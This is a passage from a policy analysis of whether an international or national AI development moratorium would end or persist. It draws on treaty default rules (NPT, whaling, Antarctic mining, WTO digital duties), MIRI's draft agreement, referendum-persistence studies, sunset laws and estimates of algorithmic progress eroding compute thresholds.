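Whether a halt ends or continues by default matters only when the two states disagree, but that may happen often over many years. Suppose each state independently has an 80 per cent chance of wanting the halt in any year. If both must agree to renew it every year, it has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving each vote and lasts 2.8 years on average. If it continues until both want to lift it, it has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of ending each year and lasts 25 years on average.

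Real governments influence each other and rarely change their minds every year. If the two states always changed their minds together, the halt would last five years on average under either rule. Longer terms also reduce the difference. If the council had to renew the halt every five years instead of every year, with the same odds at each vote, the average would rise from 2.8 years to about 14.

States can also bargain. Suppose one state gains 5 units a year from the halt and the other loses 2. Under the renewal rule, the second state can refuse to renew until the first offers it at least 2 units in compensation. Under the continuation rule, the first state doesn't have to offer anything. The halt survives in both cases, and the default determines which state bears the loss. The halt's survival depends on the default only when bargaining fails, for instance because the states cannot agree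 on compensation or run out of time.

A state that cannot lift the halt may still be able to leave the agreement. If only two states matter, one departure probably ends the halt, so a rule that the halt continues by default protects it only to the extent that leaving is difficult.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges its nuclear-armed members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed an unlimited term, but Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to commit themselves permanently. As a compromise, the negotiators agreed that after 25 years a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods (Selezneva, 2025, *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*).

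The record of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) quotes the treaty's extension clause in full. The clause required a decision by a majority of all the parties and did not let them choose to end the treaty. It also did not say what would happen if no permitted option won a majority. A deadlock would therefore have left the treaty's legal status in doubt, which gave the treaty's supporters a reason to collect votes early.

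Governments submitted three proposals. Canada proposed extending the treaty indefinitely, and Mexico proposed combining an indefinite extension with commitments on disarmament. Indonesia and several other countries proposed a series of 25-year periods, each of which would begin automatically unless a majority of members decided to end the treaty.

By the third week, Canada had signed up at least 90 of the 178 parties, enough to win a vote. But a state that lost the vote could have left the treaty with three months' notice, and a narrow victory would have weakened a treaty that depends on nearly universal membership. The parties therefore wanted a consensus if possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*.

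Supporters of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely succeeded by offering a package of measures. One decision strengthened the five-yearly review conferences, and another set goals for disarmament, including completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996. A resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which mattered to the Arab states. To avoid a vote that would have exposed the divisions, the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked the parties to agree that a majority for indefinite extension existed, which even its opponents could accept as a fact. The parties extended the treaty on this basis on 11 May 1995.

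Afterwards the parties disagreed about what they had committed to. The Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995) calls the package politically binding. The institute reports elsewhere that many people thought the extension depended on the decisions on reviews and disarmament, because the conference had adopted those first. But the operative sentence of the extension decision (NPT Review and Extension Conference, 1995) sets no conditions, and provides that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". If the nuclear powers break their promises, the other parties can complain or withdraw, but the treaty does not expire.

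The countries without nuclear weapons gave up their strongest leverage in return for promises. Since then, the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 have ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty has stayed in force each time. If renewal had required consensus, any one of these failures would have ended it.

The NPT began with a fixed first term, and its parties later made it indefinite. The default rule helps explain why the treaty has survived decades of quarrels since then, but not why the parties made it indefinite, since most of them already wanted the treaty.

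### The whaling moratorium

Whaling is better evidence of a voting rule's effect, because members have sometimes been almost evenly divided. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to reduce the limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits. But changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast for and against, so just over a quarter of those votes can keep the limits at zero.

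The Commission's scientists worked out a cautious method for calculating sustainable catches, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. Members then argued for years about inspection and other conditions and never used it. Some members opposed commercial whaling no matter how many whales there were, which Herzog and Parson call a principled conflict.

In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The catch limits stayed at zero because changing them would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018, Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling failed by 41 votes to 27.

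The countries that most wanted to hunt whales found ways out of the International Whaling Commission's moratorium. A member that formally objects to a new limit before the deadline is not bound by it, and Norway used its objection to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan had withdrawn its objection under American pressure, but it left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

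The voting rule therefore kept the moratorium in force for its willing members for about 40 years, but it did not stop countries determined to keep whaling. An AI moratorium probably could not survive such exceptions. Norwegian whaling does little harm to a country that has given up whaling, while a single state training more powerful AI could make the others feel they had to follow.

### The Antarctic mining ban

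In 1977 the countries that govern Antarctica agreed not to mine there while they negotiated rules for mining. They finished an agreement in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but it could not take effect unless every state with a territorial claim joined. Australia and France refused, which blocked the agreement, and in 1991 the countries replaced the temporary restraint with a lasting ban. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

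The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* explains that the ban on Antarctic mining does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does, and that no review takes place automatically. Until that year, the ban can be lifted only if all the consultative parties, the states that take part in decisions on Antarctica, agree. From 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, any of them can call a review conference. *The Antarctic Treaty*, by ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, also stresses that the protocol has no termination date.

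A review conference could adopt a change without unanimity, but the change would take effect only once the required states had ratified it, including all 26 that were consultative parties in 1991. The Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces two further provisions. Under the first, the ban continues unless a binding system for regulating mining is in force, so members cannot repeal it without replacing it. Under the second, if a change is still not in force three years after its adoption, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. If a change adopted in 2048 had not taken effect by 2051, for example, a state could give notice then and leave in 2053.

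The United States had insisted on this exit provision. A draft from April 1991 would have required every consultative party to consent to any change, even after 50 years. The final version gave a dissatisfied state a slow and public way to leave, and the other negotiators accepted it to keep the United States in the agreement.

The Antarctic mining ban has not yet faced a serious test. Mining there would be difficult and expensive, and in 2016 the parties declared their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. Since nobody opposes the ban or gives up much profit by keeping it, it would probably have survived under weaker rules too. AI companies and their governments would be under much greater pressure to resume development.

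### The WTO moratorium on digital duties

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software, films and music. They meant the arrangement to be temporary and had to renew it at their ministerial conferences, roughly every two years. *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026) reports that they renewed it 11 times in 27 years. The WTO decides by consensus, so any one of its 166 members could block a renewal.

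If every member had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a renewal would succeed only about 19 per cent of the time. Renewals actually succeeded much more often, presumably because most members did not care enough to object and the few that did could usually get something in return. The moratorium lapsed in 1999, after the failed conference in Seattle, but members restored it two years later at Doha.

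Before the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent, while Brazil proposed extending it until the next conference, according to TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium*. Outlook Business' *Streaming Netflix, Downloading Games May Get Costlier* reported that at the conference the United States pushed for a five-year extension and some other countries preferred two years. India, which had long opposed the moratorium, was willing to extend it to 2030 if members linked it to a dispute about intellectual property.

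Brazil then blocked the text at the last minute to protest against the lack of progress on agriculture, according to diplomatic sources in Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026). The moratorium expired on 30 March, although Brazil had itself proposed an extension and the United States wanted a longer one. This corresponds to the case in the council example where bargaining fails, and the failure ended the moratorium because expiry was the default. Brazil's objection was unrelated to digital trade, which shows how a rule that needs regular consensus gives every member repeated chances to demand concessions on other matters.

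A later meeting of the WTO's General Council also ended without a decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 8 October 2026, Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* reported no progress on any of the WTO subjects it was following.

Countries have so far largely continued to leave digital trade untaxed, even though the rule against duties has expired. In July Ambey saw little sign that they were rushing to impose duties. Governments can leave digital trade untaxed by doing nothing, and many may fear retaliation if they tax it. AI developers that had waited years to train a larger model would have much stronger reasons to go ahead once a rule against it expired.

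| Case | If members cannot agree | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1995 | Not specified | A majority of all parties, to choose the new term | Extended indefinitely |
| Commercial whaling | Zero catch limits continue | Three quarters of votes cast, to change the limits | Still in force, but Norway, Iceland and Japan found ways out |
| Antarctic mining | The ban continues | Unanimity until 2048, to lift the ban | Still in force |
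| WTO digital duties | The moratorium expires | Consensus, to renew | Lapsed in March 2026 |

The whaling and WTO cases are the clearest comparison. The whaling moratorium survived even though a narrow majority had declared it unnecessary, while the WTO moratorium lapsed even though the members that disagreed about its length had all proposed extending it. The two issues differ in many other ways, but these results are hard to explain without the voting rules.

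### Who could lift MIRI's moratorium

MIRI's draft agreement would make an AI moratorium continue by default. Scher and colleagues give it unlimited duration and put it under an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and without consensus the existing rules remain. It could also admit more states, each with a veto. In the earlier example, a third member with the same preferences would reduce the chance of lifting the halt from 4 per cent a year to 0.8 per cent and raise the halt's average length from 25 years to 125.

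Every three years the council would hold a review conference for all the parties. The conference could assess how the agreement was working, but only the council could amend it. Other countries could recommend changes, which the council would have to consider but could reject. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement.

Under the draft, the director-general of the technical body that runs the agreement could immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting posed a security risk, but these changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Either superpower could therefore let an emergency restriction expire, though neither could lift the main prohibition by itself.

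The director-general could also authorise exceptions for activities they considered safe, such as medical technology or safety evaluations, even if these required training above the normal limit. An exception would stand unless a council member vetoed it. This is probably the easiest way to relax the moratorium, because it needs no amendment. It would work for specific uses, but a council member that wanted to keep the halt would surely veto an exception for general-purpose systems.

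Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

The main paper adds that world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power before development resumes. The draft's articles on duration and amendment do not include any of the paper's conditions for resuming. The United States and China could therefore amend the agreement to resume without meeting them, and either state could still refuse even if all of them were met.

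The Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite gap, since it requires scientific consensus and public support but doesn't specify who would decide whether they had been reached. A treaty that combined these conditions with MIRI's council would be harder to end than either alone, because a substantial minority of scientists, as well as the two governments, could block its termination.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with national measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. A second phase would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining those measures. People would develop transformative AI, under human control, only in the third phase. The 20 years are a target for how long the defences should hold, not an expiry date, but a later government could still use the figure to judge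 whether the halt had gone on longer than its founders intended.

In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim suggested a default that would operate before any treaty existed. Countries would pass laws in 2023 to ban, starting in 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. The deadline would have pressured governments to create that body. If they had failed, the ban would have begun with nobody able to approve anything, as happened with American embryo research.

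MIRI's plan introduces the moratorium in stages, which Scher and colleagues offer as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. In the first two stages, the United States and China would make joint declarations, set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The halt would begin only in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world would work on the problems that prevent safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it would apply the solutions.

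The early stages would let each government see how the other behaved before accepting an agreement with no end date. The first 25 years of the NPT served a similar purpose. However, the plan does not specify who would decide when the fifth stage is complete. Under the draft's general rules, the council would again decide, so disagreement would keep the world in the fifth stage.

### The right to leave

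MIRI's draft treaty has a standard clause letting a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to remove its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After it left, the remaining members could still use sabotage or military force against the former member if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

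They also mention two ways to make leaving even harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each of them permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their use. Under the second design, the moratorium would continue by default, but approval to use the chips would need regular renewal, so a state that left would soon lose its computing power.

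Such barriers may discourage governments from joining at all. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that withdrawal clauses work like insurance, letting states accept deeper commitments. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a moratorium will benefit it by 10 units and a 20 per cent chance that circumstances will change and it will lose 60. If it can never leave, joining is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = −4, so it refuses. If it can leave when circumstances change and lose only 5, joining is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 5) = +7.

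A limited first term can have the same effect. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), which uses the NPT as an example, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that states unsure how an agreement will affect them may prefer a fixed term, after which they can renegotiate. The Antarctic walk-out clause also fits this argument, since the American government demanded it before accepting the ban.

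However, each state also cares about whether the others can leave. In the example, the right to leave makes joining attractive, but a rival may give up valuable research and then see the state withdraw a year later with its capabilities intact. The remaining members of most treaties can tolerate this risk. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, although that treaty also had unlimited duration, and no state immediately gained a decisive advantage. A state that left an AI treaty with its data centres running might gain one, so MIRI wants a withdrawing state to give up its chips first.

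The threat of force would also be more believable against some states than others. If the United States or China withdrew and kept its chips, the other would have to either attack a nuclear power or race against it, and most governments would probably prefer to race. In practice, either superpower could therefore end the moratorium by leaving, although MIRI's rules formally require both to agree. A smaller country would have no vote on the council and could not leave safely, so the consensus rule would bind most of the world more firmly than it binds the United States and China.

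### Bostrom's three forms of pause

Bostrom compares a pause by a leading company, a national moratorium and an international prohibition. He expects the risk of ossification, in which a temporary halt becomes permanent, to be lowest for the company pause and highest for the international prohibition.

A company that is ahead of its competitors could pause and use some or all of its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger were very clear, the competitor might also agree to pause, perhaps with government encouragement, but the pause would eventually end as more developers caught up. Bostrom finds this form relatively attractive but limited. He thought it was unclear in early 2026 who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months.

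A government moratorium could last longer than a voluntary pause, because competitors in the same country would have to stop too. Bostrom therefore sees a greater danger that it would outlast its usefulness. He also worries about bureaucracy, military projects that continue under an exemption, and leaders who use those projects to seize power. He thinks it might be better in theory for a government to allow development whenever a system meets safety standards, but he expects regulators would struggle to define those standards precisely enough.

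An international prohibition could avoid some of the dangers of military exemptions if it covered every new frontier system and had effective verification. But Bostrom considers ossification a particular danger of such a ban, since tight worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. The enforcement system might also grow into global totalitarianism. With looser enforcement, development might continue in the least cooperative states or in secret programmes.

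Halts differ partly in who can end them without anyone else's consent. When one company pauses, any capable competitor can end the pause by catching up. A legislature can usually repeal a national moratorium, and foreign developers can make it pointless. No single member can lift a well-enforced international prohibition that requires consensus to end, though a very powerful member may be able to leave.

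Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were nearly level when dangerous systems were about to arrive, neither could pause alone for long without falling behind. The two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Training would resume on the end date unless both governments agreed to extend the pause, so it would be much less likely to become indefinite. But the governments might have to resume before the safety work was finished.

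His ranking assumes that the halt works. A national moratorium with a large military exemption could fail to stop dangerous development and still be difficult to repeal. He presents the comparison as rough and doesn't estimate how likely any of the three forms is to ossify.

### A body that can both adapt and let go

An institution that oversees an AI moratorium needs enough power to respond to new technology, but the whaling and WTO cases show how members can paralyse an institution that needs broad agreement to act. If countries had to reach consensus every two years to adjust the limits on AI training, one country could block the change over an unrelated dispute, such as farm subsidies. Depending on the treaty's default, the limits would then either expire or stay in force unchanged and become useless as the technology advanced.

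Giving officials more discretion solves this problem but brings back Bostrom's worry about endless postponement. The institution's staff would be experts on the dangers of AI, and people might blame them for an accident but would seldom blame them for medicines that nobody invented. They might also lose their jobs when the moratorium ended. MIRI's draft partly guards against this by giving the council a veto over the technical body and limiting emergency changes to 30 days. It does not guard against a council member that wants to keep the halt for other reasons, such as a rival gaining more from resuming.

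Governments could choose a default between the two extremes, in which the moratorium runs automatically for a first term of perhaps ten years and then needs a vote to extend it. The long first term would prevent members from threatening each year to end it. Under Indonesia's milder proposal for the NPT, the treaty would have renewed automatically unless a majority voted against renewal at one of the regular votes. A fixed final date would be riskier, because members would have less reason to comply as it approached.

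The voting rule might matter more than the length of the term. Suppose the council had three members and decided by simple majority, and each member had an 80 per cent chance of wanting the halt in any year. Each year, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least two wanted to end it. If nobody abstained, the halt would end in the same years under either default, and it would last almost ten years on average. The default matters so much in MIRI's council because each member has a veto. But the United States and China would be unlikely to join a council that could outvote them on something so important to their security, so any agreement may have to give them vetoes.

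## Statistical studies of how long temporary policies last

The examples of treaty councils assumed an invented 80 per cent chance that a government would want to keep a halt. To measure the real chance, someone would have to list many temporary halts, including forgotten ones, and record how each ended. Apparently nobody has done this for technology, but researchers have studied how long laws stay in force after voters adopt them, how often American states let their agencies expire, and how many treaties have a fixed term.

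### Close referendums

Popular laws are more likely both to pass and to survive, so a high survival rate doesn't show whether passing a law makes much difference decades later. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford University, avoided this problem by comparing policies that barely won a referendum with policies that barely lost one. A measure with 50.3 per cent of the vote is probably about as popular as one with 49.7 per cent, and bad weather in one county might have reversed either result. If the narrow winners are in force much more often many years later, the vote itself is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in the outcome at the threshold for passing.

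Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies put to close referendums in American states since 1900. He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, usually half the votes. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by roughly 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

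The losing proposals did as well as they did because their supporters tried again, mostly within the first few decades. After that, the gap between winning and losing proposals hardly changed.

The 100-year figure is less certain than the others because only votes held by about 1923 were a century old when Freitas-Groff wrote. He also estimated that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average, but this estimate assumes the trend continues beyond the period he could observe.

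Freitas-Groff rated the impact of each policy on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on public budgets. Neither measure predicted how persistent the policies were, which is evidence against the explanation that policies last because nobody bothers to repeal trivial laws. When he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of passing a referendum got larger, because legislatures often repeal such policies.

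The economists Coate and Morris argued in *Policy Persistence* that people and firms invest in ways that let them benefit from a policy, which gives them more reason to defend it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence in his data of this effect or of voters changing their minds after living with a policy.

The explanation that best fits his results is that people stop paying attention. Questions tend to reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, and interest then falls whichever side wins. Policies persisted somewhat less when they directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage before the election cycle. Many policies therefore remain in force, or remain unadopted, for reasons that have little to do with what voters now want. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile by Stanford's social science institute (IRiSS), concludes that many policies are out of line with social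 welfare.

This supports Barnett's argument that a halt could outlast its usefulness, but inattention preserves whatever rule is in force when people stop paying attention, whether or not that rule is a restriction. More than 60 per cent of the proposals that narrowly lost were still not law a century later. Whether inattention prolonged or ended an AI pause would therefore depend on what happens to the pause if nobody acts.

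Whether a policy continues or expires by default can make a large difference to how long it lasts. If 80 per cent of policies are still in force after 100 years, they disappear at an average rate of only about 0.2 per cent a year. A halt that needed renewal every two years would need a 99.6 per cent chance of success at each renewal to match this. With a 90 per cent chance each time, it would have about a one in three chance of surviving ten renewals.

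Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums. However, proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. The first vote seems to matter less when legislators can easily adjust the terms. They could adjust a compute threshold this way, so opponents who couldn't repeal an AI halt might still persuade Congress to raise the threshold until it no longer stopped anyone.

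### Laws that expire

The first substantive law that the US Congress passed, in 1789, imposed duties on imports and was due to expire in 1796. Temporary laws have become more common in recent decades. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that they suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little about a new danger and an expiry date makes them reconsider once they know more. He bases this argument on theory and a case study of laws against domestic terrorism, and does not count how many temporary laws expired. Kysar (2011) disputes that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

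Legislatures sometimes make temporary provisions permanent. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until 2020, when they lapsed.

Most of the statistics concern state agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 states had one by the early 1980s. Under such a law, a board or a piece of legislation expires on a certain date unless the legislature renews it (Baugus and Bose 2015, *Sunset Legislation in the States*). The interval is typically four to twelve years. Before the date, auditors or legislative staff usually review the board and recommend closing it, changing it or leaving it alone.

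Common Cause, a campaign group that promoted these laws, counted 271 boards and agencies that states had closed by 1982. A later count put the total at 325 in January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, closures fell from about 45 a year to about eight. The first reviews may have removed the boards that nobody needed, or legislators may have lost interest in closing agencies. Neither count includes the agencies that states reviewed and kept, so we can't calculate the share of reviewed agencies that states closed.

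As a rough estimate, Texas has closed an agency after about 13 per cent of its sunset reviews. *Ribbon Cutting*, from Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, credits the programme with eliminating 42 agencies since 1977. The state's sunset commission reviewed 13 entities in its 2024–25 cycle, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). The estimate assumes that every two-year cycle covered 13 entities, for a total of about 310 reviews. The rate would be lower if earlier cycles were larger.

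*Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* judges that legislators extended most sunset legislation without real scrutiny. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (2021) likewise argues that although some temporary laws expire, many are extended repeatedly, and that these renewals themselves create inertia. Both are general assessments, and neither gives a renewal rate that we could apply to an AI pause.

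Even an accurate renewal rate would mix deliberate decisions with routine ones. In October 2025 the Illinois legislature approved a single bill that extended the expiry dates of numerous laws and pilot programmes. According to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Omnibus Legislative Clean-Up Bill Approved* (2025), the bill also re-enacted several provisions that the state had unintentionally allowed to expire. Neither a routine extension nor an accidental lapse is much evidence of what legislators wanted.

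Legislators who tire of renewals can also make temporary policies continue by default. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* notes that one state's agencies used to expire every six years, but the state abolished this rule in 1992. Its legislature now has to pass a bill to close an agency. A legislature could likewise make an AI pause indefinite with one vote to remove its expiry date.

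Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 statistical study of whether sunset laws bring economic benefits. The gains were most consistent for laws that put agencies up for review, though they varied considerably between states. Quandt concludes that sunset laws work best when legislators might really let something expire and must actively choose to renew it, and that otherwise the expiry dates become symbolic.

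*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models which temporary laws legislators will renew. In the model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would apply after the law expired, not on the temporary policy itself. For an AI pause, that permanent policy might be unrestricted training. Legislators who found this unacceptable when they voted for the pause would probably still find it unacceptable when the pause was about to expire. On this model, the best way to keep a pause temporary is to prepare a permanent policy they could accept, for example by setting up an effective regulator, because they would then be more willing to let the pause lapse.

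The record of state agencies may overstate how often legislators would renew a ban. An agency has employees and clients who lobby to keep it, while the companies affected by a ban lobby to end it. In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 even though polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. An agency running an AI moratorium would have staff with an interest in keeping the agency alive, but it would face much wealthier opponents than most state boards do.

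A temporary law can also change behaviour permanently. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) suggest using temporary laws to nudge people towards better choices. Their examples include smoking bans and seat belt requirements, as Ayres (2014) notes in a reply. After a smoking ban expired, some bars might stay smoke-free because their customers had come to prefer it. The argument is about what could happen and doesn't include a count of cases. It seems unlikely to apply to AI companies, since a company that kept pausing out of habit would fall behind any competitor that resumed.

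### Treaties with a fixed term

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, whose argument about fixed terms in the NPT was discussed earlier, has also collected data on how states design treaties. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series: 103 on economics, 47 on security, 43 on the environment and 41 on human rights. The sample therefore includes many obscure agreements that a historian looking for interesting cases would miss.

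Fixed terms are common in international agreements, so a temporary AI treaty would not be unusual. Koremenos found that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how its benefits will be divided in the future. Governments considering an AI moratorium would be very unsure of this, because they would not know who would be ahead when it ended or how much they would have given up. Her findings suggest that they would prefer a limited first term to the unlimited duration in MIRI's draft.

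The data cover the terms states wrote into their agreements and don't measure how often fixed-term agreements lapsed or became permanent. The NPT, for example, would count as a fixed-term treaty even though its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Tracking what happened to the agreements would help, but simply comparing fixed-term and unlimited treaties could still mislead us. If states choose fixed terms when they doubt they will want to continue, those treaties may end sooner because of the doubts rather than the expiry date. Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by comparing policies that narrowly won a vote with policies that narrowly lost. Treaty terms are negotiated, so they offer no obvious equivalent of a close vote for separating the two effects.

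### Applying the results to an AI moratorium

The close-referendum study is the strongest of this evidence, but most of the differences between the policies it covers and an AI moratorium would make a moratorium less likely to last. An American state has courts and police to enforce its laws, and companies there can't opt out. An international halt would have no comparable enforcement, and a powerful member could withdraw, which would make a treaty considerably less likely to last. This matters less for a national moratorium, although foreign competition would still put pressure on the government to end it.

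An AI halt would also cost companies and governments far more than most state policies do. Freitas-Groff found that a policy's expected effect on public budgets did not predict persistence, so moderate costs may make little difference, but his sample could hardly have included anything comparable to halting the AI industry's main work. Companies that had paid for chips and data centres would have a strong reason to keep fighting the halt, much as Coate and Morris expect firms to defend policies they have invested in.

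Fading public attention seems to help ordinary laws last, but it might not help a halt on AI. AI affects many people and gets heavy news coverage, and both were associated with weaker persistence in the referendum data. However, Freitas-Groff described this effect as fairly modest, and public interest might fade during a long halt.

The consensus rule in MIRI's draft, however, could make a moratorium last longer, because it would make repeal much harder than it is for most state laws. Freitas-Groff found somewhat fewer repeals in states that require more than a simple majority to pass a referendum, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive. Fear of unrestricted development would also make renewal more likely if governments had prepared no other safeguards.

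A policy adopted without an expiry date lasts unless it is repealed, while a temporary pause must first be extended or made permanent. If there were a 30 per cent chance that a legislature would remove a pause's expiry date, and an 80 per cent chance that the resulting law would still be in force decades later, the chance of a lasting moratorium by this route would be 24 per cent. The referendum study gives some support for the 80 per cent figure, at least for ordinary domestic laws, but none for the 30 per cent figure. The House bill of September 2026 would largely remove the need for an extension, because its pause would continue until a new department was ready. It is therefore closer to the laws that Freitas-Groff studied than a six-month pause or a fixed-term treaty would be.

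## Enforcing a pause while chips and algorithms improve

A law can stay in force for decades after it has stopped working. A compute threshold is especially likely to become ineffective in this way as methods improve, because it limits the computation used to train a system, while the danger comes from what the system can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it.

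### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement limits training, chips and research. The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it modifies a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
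| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

The draft sets its upper limit below the training compute of recent systems, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, so the draft forbids large modifications to them.

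Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. Small groups of chips outside declared sites could therefore do modest training, but would be too slow for a prohibited run to be practical.

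The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

### How quickly better algorithms weaken the limits

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as how much the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, which comes from a study by Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) of language models from 2012 to 2023. That study covered only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training.

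Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined the results of 38 standard tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. To separate better methods from larger training runs, they assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is the computation used to train it, k is the gain from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods. On average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, more computation.

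Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress separately from each of the three Llama families and got factors of 5, 4 and 20 a year. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of capability is falling, using models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level, its author tracked the least computation any model had used to reach it. That minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

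This method is sensitive to a few unusual models. The detailed results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about 2× per year at one capability level to about 30,000× at another, which one commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter added that newer models may be tuned to the tests, and that many do more computation while answering, which training FLOP does not include.

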